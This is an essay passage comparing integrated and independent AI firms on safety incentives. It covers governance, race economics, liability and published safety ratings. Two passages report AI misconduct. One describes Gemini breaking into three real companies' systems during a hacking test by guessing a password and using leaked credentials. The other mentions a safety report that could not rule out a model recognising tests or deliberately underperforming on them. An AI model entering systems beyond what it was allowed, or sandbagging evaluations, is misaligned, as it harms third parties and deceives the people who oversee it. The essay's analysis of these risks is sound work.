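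*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes three anonymous DeepMind engineers who said that, without its own chief executive, the lab was losing some of its independence. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Both could be true, because a lab can choose its own research while its parent decides which products to release.

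Google also reportedly moved many of the people who assess Gemini's risks out of DeepMind. In *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, published on the Russian technology site iXBT, the pseudonymous Darth Sahara (2026) wrote that about 90 specialists would move in September to the division that handles public policy and government relations. They assess threats including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. The move could protect them from managers with release deadlines, but it could also make them answer to people whose job is to defend Google's interests to governments. Its effect on oversight depends largely on whether they can still delay a release.

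Google set its own rules for severe AI risks in its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model would be seriously dangerous without extra protection. Google tests its models against these levels and is supposed to strengthen its safeguards when a model reaches one. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reports that Google has raised its security level for three types of capability. Google has also added "tracked" tiers below the critical levels for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These lower tiers give it a reason to watch a model before the model reaches a critical level.

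Google applied both kinds of threshold to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent external testing and the possibility that the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed on them. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. He also found many of the scores in the 217-page report impossible to interpret, which limits how well an outsider can check Google's judgement. Google at first gave access only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

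The final decision on a release stays inside the company. Pichai can overrule Kavukcuoglu, Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai, and Google's founders have the votes to replace the board. Google can also rewrite the framework.

Outsiders have some power, but little of it comes from Google's promises. Google voluntarily gave the US government early access to Argon, and in September Pichai signed a voluntary White House accord in which companies pledged to police their own risks. A government can still intervene by other means. In June 2026, the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos and Fable models. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, but it doesn't let the state choose how strict those frameworks are.

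### Did integration absorb the safeguards?

Google's ownership of DeepMind mattered in 2021. DeepMind needed Google's consent to change its legal structure, and when Google refused, Google executives took over the review of DeepMind's research. An independent supplier or lender could have stopped supplying or funding DeepMind, but it could not have put its own managers in charge of that review.

Google's decisions about military work show what the staff lost as a result. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan reports that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, campaigned internally for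 months and tried to enlist Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, before resigning in June. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the episode a cautionary tale because Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing like it would happen.

But integration does not explain the Pentagon agreement well, because OpenAI, an independent lab, signed a similar one, as did xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic, which is also independent and did not need a parent company's permission, refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by declaring it a supply-chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products.

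Money may have limited DeepMind's freedom as much as ownership did. In 2017 the lab charged other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services, about a quarter of the £200 million it spent on staff, and lost £282 million. By 2019 its annual loss had risen to £477 million. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes Google's cash as the one thing that OpenAI and Anthropic still lack. A nonprofit DeepMind would have needed someone to cover its losses and supply its computing power, and Google would have been the obvious candidate. Google could then have influenced the lab by threatening to withdraw, much as cloud companies can influence Anthropic. But unlike a division of Google, a separate DeepMind could have looked for other backers, as Anthropic did.

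The original safeguards may never have been tested, so it is also hard to say that Google defeated them. The 2014 agreement applied to AGI, and no public record shows the ethics board trying to stop a project and Google overruling it. The nonprofit structure was never set up. The health panel did operate, but it had no veto for Google to override. This history shows that Google declined to give up control, but not how a board with real power would have handled a dangerous model or a lucrative military contract.

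Being inside Google could also have given safety-minded researchers influence they would have lacked at a separate lab. For more than three years Hassabis ran the unit that built Gemini, and Argon's cautious release is at least consistent with such influence. Researchers could also threaten to leave, and Hodson thought in 2019 that their loyalty to Hassabis gave him considerable power over Google. But this kind of influence depends on individuals, and Google can remove it by reorganising. Turner's campaign failed despite access to senior colleagues, and in May 2026 some of DeepMind's London staff launched a union bid to regain leverage. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service.

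Ownership is the best of these explanations for why the independence talks failed, and dependence on Google's money helps explain why the founders had so little bargaining power. Neither establishes that Gemini is less safe than a model from an independent DeepMind would have been. In 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body within the US government to govern every company that produces a frontier model. It would be modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, and could be created without Google's permission, unlike the ethics board he negotiated in 2013.

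## Does defending an existing business make integrated firms race harder?

ChatGPT alarmed Google's management, who feared for the company's search advertising business. Most integrated AI firms own an existing business that AI could either damage or improve. Economists have long studied how such a business affects a firm's interest in new technology, and two of their best-known results point in opposite directions. One is that an established firm (an "incumbent") has less reason to innovate than a newcomer, and the other is that it will outspend any newcomer to develop the technology first.

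Racing harder can mean spending more or taking less care in order to be early. The two economic results concern spending, and a later model of AI development deals with care.

### Two results about incumbents

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) compared what an invention is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. The monopolist already makes a profit, which the invention partly replaces, so it gains only the difference. The outside inventor has no old profit to lose. Economists call this the replacement effect.

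Suppose an incumbent earns 100 a year from its existing product. It would earn 110 if it alone had a new product, because many buyers would switch from the old one. If a rival got the new product, the incumbent's profit would fall to 40 and the rival would also earn 40. As long as no rival can develop the product, the incumbent gains only 10 from it and will refuse to pay a development cost of 15. A newcomer would pay that cost because it would earn 40 from the product.

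Once a rival can also develop the product, the incumbent can no longer count on keeping its 100. It will earn 110 if it wins the race and 40 if it loses, so winning is worth 70 to it but only 40 to the rival. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery published this result in 1982, and Gilbert's *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) restates it. In their model, the race is an auction for a patent, and the firm that spends the most on research always wins. The incumbent outbids the rival to keep it out of the market, which economists call pre-emption.

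In general, let M be the incumbent's profit if it wins, I its profit if it loses, and R the rival's profit if the rival wins. The incumbent will pay more than the rival if M − I > R, or equivalently M > I + R. This means that a single seller must earn more than two competitors would earn together, which is common because competition lowers prices. In this example, the single seller would earn 110 and the two competitors 80. The condition fails if the rival would attract many customers whom the incumbent could not reach. If the rival could earn 80, for instance, it would outbid the incumbent, which would pay at most 70. If the new product made the old one worthless, either firm would earn 110 by winning and nothing by losing, so neither would have a reason to bid more than the other.

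The two results are compatible because they describe different situations. Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent. He wrote that a temporary monopoly, which newcomers could break with their own inventions, should count as closer to competition.

### When pre-emption fails

The firm that spends most on research may still lose, so research rarely works like an auction. In a 1983 paper, *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, the economist Jennifer Reinganum assumed that spending raises a firm's chance of success without guaranteeing it. In her model, the incumbent spends less than its challenger when the new product makes the old one worthless. The incumbent keeps earning 100 until somebody succeeds, so it gains only 10 more by making the discovery a year sooner, while the challenger gains the full 110. The replacement effect therefore returns even though the incumbent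 faces a threat.

An incumbent may also be able to buy a technology that a rival invents first. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that pre-emption depends on a ban on selling the patent afterwards. If firms can trade the patent, the firm that is better at research wins the race, and if that firm is a rival, it can then sell the patent to the incumbent.

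The auction also fits AI poorly because no patent gives the winner sole use of frontier models. Google could not have kept ChatGPT off the market by spending more on its own chatbot, but it could still respond after ChatGPT launched. In the example, suppose the rival has already launched, leaving the incumbent with 40, and a matching product would raise this to 60. The incumbent now gains 20 by launching, twice what it would have gained when it was safe.

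Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured these opposing forces among makers of hard disk drives between 1981 and 1998, when the industry moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. He estimated how readily buyers substituted one size for the other, and inferred the cost of innovating from firms' decisions to adopt the new size, wait or leave. He then simulated the industry with each incentive switched off in turn (described in an earlier draft, Igami 2011). Incumbents moved more slowly than newcomers, even though they had strong reasons to pre-empt them and could innovate more cheaply. The loss of sales from their old drives explained at least 57% of this gap. This is evidence that the replacement effect can outweigh the incentive to pre-empt even in a threatened industry, although disk drive makers did not face anything as sudden as ChatGPT.

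### A race in which speed costs safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

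Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all n teams choose the same safety level s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the team's expected gain is seε/μ. But it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases lowering its safety makes a disaster more likely, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), and no team then benefits from changing its choice alone. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams makes each one less careful, because each is less likely to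 win and so has less to fear from its own carelessness.

When every team knows every capability, the leader always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. A leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 would run a 70% risk of disaster. The table gives the overall risk when μ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

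| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. More teams usually make it more dangerous too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

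### What integration changes in the race

The model contains no chips, clouds or existing businesses, but the earlier example shows how an existing business might matter. Suppose a disaster would leave both firms with nothing. The incumbent gets 110 if it wins and 40 if its rival does, so its enmity is 1 − 40/110, or about 0.64. The rival gets 40 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so its enmity is 1, the maximum. The incumbent would pay more money to win, but it has less reason to gamble with safety, because a disaster would destroy the 40 it would still have if its rival won.

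This advantage disappears if defeat would ruin the incumbent, since its enmity is then also 1. The advantage also depends on how much of the reputational and legal damage from a disaster falls on the responsible firm. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, so their formulas cannot be used to calculate a figure for this race, in which enmities differ.

Owning compute could make a firm more careful if it produced a comfortable lead. Google probably lacked one at the end of 2025, because Epoch AI's estimates for Google DeepMind and OpenAI were close. Integration also affects what competitors know, since a cloud company that rents machines to a rival lab can see the lab's computing needs. In most versions of the model, such knowledge increases the risk. A merger between a lab and a cloud company need not change the number of teams, unless it keeps new labs out.

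### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had most of what it needed for a product like ChatGPT well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017 and used it to build the chatbot Meena in 2020. The Meena team wanted to put the model into Google Assistant, but executives objected, according to *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Google also did not release Meena's successor, LaMDA, as a rival to search.

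The replacement effect is an obvious explanation. Advertising brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue in 2021, and a chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on ads. Grant and Metz described this problem in The New York Times in December 2022, and a former Google employee, Amr Awadallah, told them the company had "a business model issue".

The executives said instead that Meena did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. A spokesman also said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product people could safely use every day, as Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports. Either explanation would account for the delay, so they are hard to separate. Meta's experience suggests that the executives' reason was at least partly true. Three months before ChatGPT, Meta released a chatbot,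 BlenderBot, which its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, called boring "because it was made safe", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). A chatbot threatened Facebook's advertising much less directly than it threatened search advertising, so Meta's caution probably came from fear of bad publicity, and some of Google's may have too.

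Google may also have thought it was safely ahead. Gilbert surveys models in which past research improves a firm's chances, and in some of them the leader reduces its effort while a follower spends more to catch up.

ChatGPT's release quickly changed Google's behaviour. Management declared a "code red", and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products. Quartz reported that the AI team had 100 days to build a competitor. According to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*, Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared and a day before Microsoft planned to show a new version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT. Victor reports in *Google's 'Wartime' Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that managers told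 the Bard team to work at "Bard speed", meaning much faster than usual.

Google still depended on advertising in those ten weeks, and Bard ran on LaMDA, a model Google already had. The main change was that a rival had released a chatbot, which supports the view that a threat can make a reluctant incumbent hurry. But ChatGPT also showed how much people wanted a chatbot and how many errors they would tolerate. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* adds that ChatGPT would absorb criticism that might otherwise fall on whoever came next. Google therefore had reasons to hurry that were unrelated to defending search.

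The evidence that Google took less care is weaker than the evidence that it sped up. Employees at Google and Meta told journalists in January 2023 about pressure to move faster, which could push safety concerns aside. But Fortune (2023) reports that Google announced Bard as an experimental service in testing, and the company at first gave the public only limited access. Sissie Hsiao, who ran the Gemini app, later described the instruction as "quality over speed, but fast". No published comparison of Google's safety work before and after the code red settles the question.

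### Later evidence from Google, Microsoft and Meta

By May 2026 the conflict between AI and advertising looked less serious. Google said regular users of Gemini had more than doubled in a year to 900 million. It had added AI to its most important products and was finding ways to use it to earn more from advertising, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026).

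Economic theory also allows for this. Arrow studied inventions that lower the cost of making an existing product, but a firm with a new product can often keep selling the old one and charge different customers different prices. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can then have a stronger incentive to innovate than a competitor. In one of its models, this happens exactly when the new product is of higher quality. If AI raises Google's advertising profit, Google has a reason to develop it quickly even without a threat from OpenAI, so Google's speed in 2026 is poor evidence of a defensive race.

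Microsoft's search engine was far smaller than Google's, so it had little search revenue to lose and much to gain by adding a chatbot. It relied on technology from a newcomer, OpenAI, in which it had invested $13 billion by 2023, according to Fortune. This resembles Salant's argument that an incumbent need not win the research race if it can make a deal with the winner, although Microsoft never had a patent that would shut out Google. Microsoft does have a very large office software business to protect, but its own models still trail the leading ones.

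Mark Zuckerberg's decision in 2025 to put frontier AI first is harder to classify, because he may have been defending Meta against future rivals or pursuing a new business.

Braithwaite observes that the largest technology companies avoided direct competition for decades, each earning large profits in its own field, but now compete openly. He compares Anthropic's position to Netscape's, which led the web browser market until Microsoft overtook it. On this view, an integrated firm can arrive late and still win. That may give it less reason to rush at the start, and it gives independent rivals more reason to do so.

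### Labs with nothing to defend

A firm can race without an existing business to defend. The race model would predict this, since a team that gets nothing if it loses has the maximum enmity. OpenAI had no search engine or social network to protect when it released ChatGPT, and Grant and Metz noted that newer companies may be more willing to risk complaints for growth. OpenAI and Anthropic have since rapidly increased their spending on computing power.

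The independent labs are an imperfect comparison, however, because integrated firms helped fund them. Microsoft financed OpenAI while challenging Google's search business, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. Without this money, the labs might have grown more slowly.

OpenAI and Anthropic now have businesses to defend too, though they own few of the layers beneath their products. ChatGPT is popular with the public and Claude brings in billions of dollars, so either lab could lose customers to a better model, much as Google feared losing searches. Long contracts for computing power may add to the pressure.

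Google's motive for racing in 2022 came from owning search, and a search company that rented all its servers would have had the same motive. Integration mattered more for how Google could respond. Google already had a language model and the researchers to turn it into a product, and its management could reassign them without negotiating with a supplier. A less integrated search company might have had to rely on OpenAI, as Microsoft did.

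## Do integrated firms bear more of the cost when their AI fails?

A factory that can dump waste in a river for free will probably dump more than one that has to pay for the damage. Economists say a firm "internalises" a cost when it pays for harm that would otherwise fall on other people. The case for integrated AI firms is that they would internalise more of the cost of an AI failure because they have more to lose. If Gemini helped someone cause a disaster, victims could claim against Google, which makes large profits from search, and customers might stop trusting its other products. A small lab might go bankrupt before it had fully compensated the victims.

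### How much a court can collect

Suppose an AI system has a probability p of causing harm H, and its developer has assets A. If H exceeds A, victims can collect at most A, even if courts always hold the developer responsible. The developer's expected payment is then at most p × A, which is less than the expected harm of p × H. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it cannot pay everything it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses a theoretical model of accidents, in which a firm with assets smaller than the harm takes too little care under strict liability, which applies regardless of fault.

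The table works this out for two hypothetical firms and a 1% chance of an accident.

| Harm if the accident happens | Expected harm | Expected payment, firm worth $20 billion | Expected payment, firm worth $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $2 billion | $0.2 billion (10%) | $2 billion (100%) |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $0.2 billion (0.2%) | $30 billion (30%) |

Suppose a safety measure costs $0.5 billion and halves the chance of the $200 billion accident. It prevents $1 billion of expected harm, so it is worth buying. The $3 trillion firm will buy it because its expected payment falls by $1 billion, but the $20 billion firm will not, because it saves only $0.1 billion. In the $10 trillion case, halving the risk would prevent $50 billion of expected harm, but even the larger firm would pay no more than $15 billion to do so.

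*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies this idea to frontier AI, cites strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental liability. In AI, the effect is probably greatest among small companies that build products on other firms' models. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) calls it particularly acute in AI legal advice, which often comes from young companies with little money.

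The leading independent labs are no longer small. Anthropic's market value passed $2 trillion when it listed, ten times the $200 billion claim in the example. But its value depends largely on future sales of Claude, and an accident big enough to produce such a claim could destroy those sales. If the company lost 95% of its value, victims could collect about $100 billion at most. Alphabet would still have its search engine and data centres after a similar accident. Anthropic's shareholders would still lose heavily, which gives them a reason to be careful, but victims would have a better chance of compensation from a defendant with other businesses.

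Those other businesses don't have to involve AI. An oil company that bought a lab would offer victims the same protection, because the protection depends on the owner's wealth and diversification. Integration matters here only because integrated firms often have both.

### What lost trust adds

Integration has a more direct effect on reputation, because an integrated firm often sells its AI inside its other products or under the same name. Let R be the value the firm loses when customers leave after an accident. Its owners' expected loss is p × min(A, H + R), since they cannot lose more than the firm is worth.

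If R is $300 billion for the $3 trillion firm, the $200 billion accident costs it a total of $500 billion. The firm's expected loss is then $5 billion, two and a half times the expected harm, so it may take more care than liability alone would justify. The $20 billion firm's expected loss stays at $0.2 billion whatever R is, because the damages alone would bankrupt it. Reputation matters even more when nobody sues, because the larger firm would still expect to lose $3 billion from reputational damage alone.

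A single-product lab could lose a larger share of its value than Google would, and its managers might care more about the company's survival than about the dollars at stake. Anthropic also sells itself partly on safety, so a failure could weaken its appeal to customers. The comparison therefore favours integrated firms only if managers respond to the dollar loss.

### Four episodes at Google and Meta

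In February 2023, a promotional video showed Google's new chatbot, Bard, wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% in a day, and the company lost $100 billion in market value (Coulter and Bensinger, *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*). Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said Google had hesitated to announce a chatbot because of such mistakes (Fortune, 2023), which is direct evidence that fear of embarrassment had slowed the company.

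The fall in the share price is harder to interpret. A wrong answer about a telescope hurts nobody, so investors were unlikely to be estimating the cost of harm. Coulter and Bensinger also blame a disappointing company event and the fear that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. If investors were punishing Google for falling behind, they gave its managers a reason to release a better chatbot soon, but not necessarily a safer one.

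A year later, Google reacted quickly when its Gemini app produced inaccurate and offensive images of people. It suspended the feature only three weeks after launch (Raghavan, 2024, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*). In a note to staff, published in part by Michigan Public (2024), Sundar Pichai called the results unacceptable and promised structural changes, better launch procedures and more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This is the clearest case of concern for reputation making an integrated firm suspend a feature. The conditions were unusually favourable, however, because any user could see the fault and post a picture of it. A model's ability to help someone make a weapon would be harder to detect.

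On 15 September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed Muse by several months to work on safety and security. He argued that every lab already has good reasons to be careful, because labs "face significant liability" for harm and people won't use agents that ignore their wishes. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces the post.

Zuckerberg used the delay as his main example in arguing that labs can set a safe pace without waiting for others to slow down. He gave no dates or test results, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was due to safety and how much to ordinary problems with an unfinished product. His reasons also apply to independent labs, which face lawsuits and need users' trust. He did not mention any risk to Facebook or Instagram, the businesses that set Meta apart from those labs.

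The last episode was an accident that the public could not see. In May 2026 the security firm Irregular was testing Gemini's hacking skills on a fictional company and had accidentally left the model connected to the internet. A real company had the same name, and Gemini guessed a password and entered its system. It got into two other companies with login details from public online repositories, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google said the model stopped each time after identifying the target as a real company and did no harm. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that Google made sure the three companies knew, and that it worked with Irregular on changes to the firm's tests, as Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports.

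The public learned of the breach only on 18 September, when Google confirmed a report in the Wall Street Journal. Irregular had told the affected labs in late July, at least seven weeks earlier. Google said it didn't need to announce the breach because its safeguards had worked and the model had not acted against its training, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed similar incidents in Irregular's tests.

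Google may have sincerely thought the breach too minor to announce. But a firm with a valuable reputation has a reason to hide accidents as well as to prevent them, and hiding them is easier. Reputation therefore restrains a firm best when outsiders can find out what happened. Meta also has a reputation to protect and did disclose its incident, so integration alone does not explain Google's silence.

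### Are integrated firms safer in practice?

If greater exposure to loss made firms more careful, integrated firms should do well in comparisons of safety practices. Two nonprofits publish detailed ratings. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Ratings from SaferAI, a research organisation, appear in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the written safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

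The table shows the frontier developers, with Microsoft and Amazon for comparison. The index's overall scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Firm | Type | Future of Life Institute, overall | Same index, governance | Stelling and colleagues, overall | Same study, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | 2.66 | B | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | Independent | 2.28 | C | 33% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | Integrated | 2.01 | C− | 20% | 11% |
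| Meta | Integrated | 1.32 | D+ | 21% | 15% |
| xAI | Integrated | 0.65 | F | 16% | 16% |
| Microsoft | Hard to classify | – | – | 18% | 24% |
| Amazon | Hard to classify | – | – | 18% | 22% |

Both independent labs outscore all three integrated firms in both ratings. Even so, no company scores above a C+ in the index, and a company that adopted the best practices found anywhere in the SaferAI study would still score only 51%.

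Five firms are too few to establish that integration is the cause. OpenAI and Anthropic began with explicit commitments to safety, which could explain their lead regardless of who owns the data centres. The gap between OpenAI and Google in the index is also fairly small, and they have the same grades for risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. Independent developers can also score badly. Cohere, a smaller developer, came last in the SaferAI study with 8%, and the French company Mistral came last in the index with 0.33.

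The raters' criteria account for part of the gap. One indicator in the index is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. This favours a lab with a body like Anthropic's trust over a division of Alphabet, so it partly measures ownership. The index also counts harm from products already in use. On this measure, one reviewer criticised Meta over children's safety, citing a $375 million jury finding. A firm with billions of users has more opportunities to cause such harm, even if it takes as much care as a smaller one.

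Both ratings rely heavily on what firms choose to publish. The index's reviewers could not verify companies' claims and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Stelling and colleagues scored only written commitments, so a firm that does careful work but promises little gets a low score. They put Google just below Meta, partly because Google's policy leaves so much to the company's discretion, whereas the index rates Google well above Meta. Their scores predate the rewritten policy Anthropic published in February 2026.

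A written promise can also make a firm look more careful than it is. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests, despite a commitment to share its evaluation results. xAI's draft policy set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones on cyberattacks. The final policy, published a month after the model's release, left those limits out. Google also released Gemini 2.5 in 2025 before publishing a safety report on it, so the risk of losses was not enough to make either firm publish on time.

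Independent labs have also had problems with timing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work only after the model had been in broad internal use for a period. The institute also found that two independent firms, Anthropic and OpenAI, and two integrated ones, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

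### Why the cost may not reach the firm

The liability formula assumes that courts can reach all of a firm's assets. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but do not have to pay a company's remaining debts. The same rule normally protects a parent company from claims against its subsidiary. If Anthropic's Claude caused a catastrophe, Google could lose its stake in Anthropic, worth more than $100 billion, but victims would normally have no claim on Google's other assets. They could pursue Google itself if the catastrophe were caused by its own model, Gemini. An integrated firm might try to get similar protection by moving its models into a subsidiary with few assets, though this would be awkward for Google, which builds Gemini into Search and many other products.

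Victims also have to win their case, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains why a developer's negligence may be hard to prove. An AI agent can act in ways that are difficult to foresee, and a developer can argue that a user who deliberately got around its safeguards broke the chain of causation. Some harms may never lead to a claim, because if a criminal uses several models to plan an attack and deletes the records, nobody may ever find out which of them helped. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* adds that providers often limit their liability by contract, and that people who turn to cheap AI services can rarely afford to sue.

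These obstacles can cancel the effect of a firm's greater wealth. If victims of the $200 billion accident could prove their case only one time in ten, the $3 trillion firm's expected payment would fall from $2 billion to $0.2 billion. That is no more than the $20 billion firm would expect to pay if it lost every case. A rich defendant can also afford better lawyers, so victims may be less likely to prove their case against an integrated firm.

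Delay reduces the cost further. To a firm that discounts future payments at 10% a year, $200 billion due in ten years is equivalent to about $77 billion today, and the executives who approved the model may have left by then. Meta's settlement over children's safety, for instance, followed years of complaints. Fines can be quicker than lawsuits, but California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million for each violation of a developer's own safety policy. That is too little to affect a company of Meta's size.

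Famous brands have also survived their AI failures. Gemini attracted hundreds of millions of regular users despite the Bard error and the offensive images. People may keep using a product they distrust if it comes with their phone or their colleagues depend on it. Distribution, one of the main advantages of integration, can therefore protect a firm from losing customers and so weaken its incentive to be careful.

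Governments could make developers bear more of the cost by requiring insurance. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes rules based on those for nuclear power. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic accidents, so victims would not need to prove negligence. This liability would have a limit, and developers would have to insure against it. A lab with few assets would pay for its risks in advance through premiums, so it would lose much of the benefit of being judgment proof (too poor to pay damages), and an integrated firm's greater wealth would matter less. Victims would still bear any losses above the limit.

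Insurance has its own drawbacks. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful when insurers can observe how much care they take, but can make them less careful when insurers cannot. This is a serious problem for AI because outsiders struggle to interpret even the safety reports that firms publish. Financial requirements can also exclude firms with few assets. If every developer had to show that it could pay for a $200 billion accident, new labs might be unable to enter, leaving frontier AI to firms that are already rich.

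## What changes when a new model reaches billions of users at once?

The harm a faulty model does depends partly on how many people use it before its developer notices the fault. A firm that owns a search engine or a messaging app can offer a new model to all its existing users at once, as Google did with Hydrogen in Search, without persuading them to install anything. An independent lab has to attract users first, although OpenAI has attracted more than a billion.

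### Default placement and chosen apps

A default is whatever happens when the user does nothing. People using Google Search type into the same box as before, and Google's servers determine whether they get links, generated text or both. Nothing changes on the user's device, so Google can quickly switch on a model for one country or the whole world.

A messaging service can do much the same. When Meta added its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Türkiye in October 2025, users could reach it through an icon, the search bar or a command typed in a chat. They did not need a separate app and could not remove the icon, according to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*. The owner of an operating system can install an assistant with a routine update. AI features in office software usually spread more slowly, because employers decide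 whether to pay for them.

A separate app takes more effort to adopt, because people have to hear about it, sign up and remember to open it. Meta has also tried this approach, with a personal agent called Muse. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by October 2026, and about a quarter of them used it on a given day, according to KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). That is roughly 2.5 million people, while Meta (2026) reports that 3.64 billion use at least one of its main apps each day. The comparison exaggerates the effect of making a product the default, since Muse was a month or two old, excluded children and was available in two countries. Mark Zuckerberg said expansion would take time because the agent needs so much computing power, as TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reports. A chip shortage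 can also hold back a default launch.

Companies count their users differently, and some publish no total. Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom* reports that daily users of Microsoft's Copilot rose nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, but ServerNews' *Microsoft опубликовала квартальный отчёт* notes that chief executive Satya Nadella gave no exact number. Meta's latest results omit a total for Meta AI, but Pichai (2026) gave several totals for Google in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, and AP's *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026) has a newer one for the Gemini app. The table uses older company figures where the latest results gave none.

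| Service | How people come to use it | Company's count | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | Appears above search results | Over 2 billion a month | Google, July 2025 |
| Google AI Mode | Conversational option within Search | Over 1 billion a month | Pichai, July 2026 |
| Gemini app | Separate app, preinstalled on many Android phones | 1 billion | AP, October 2026 |
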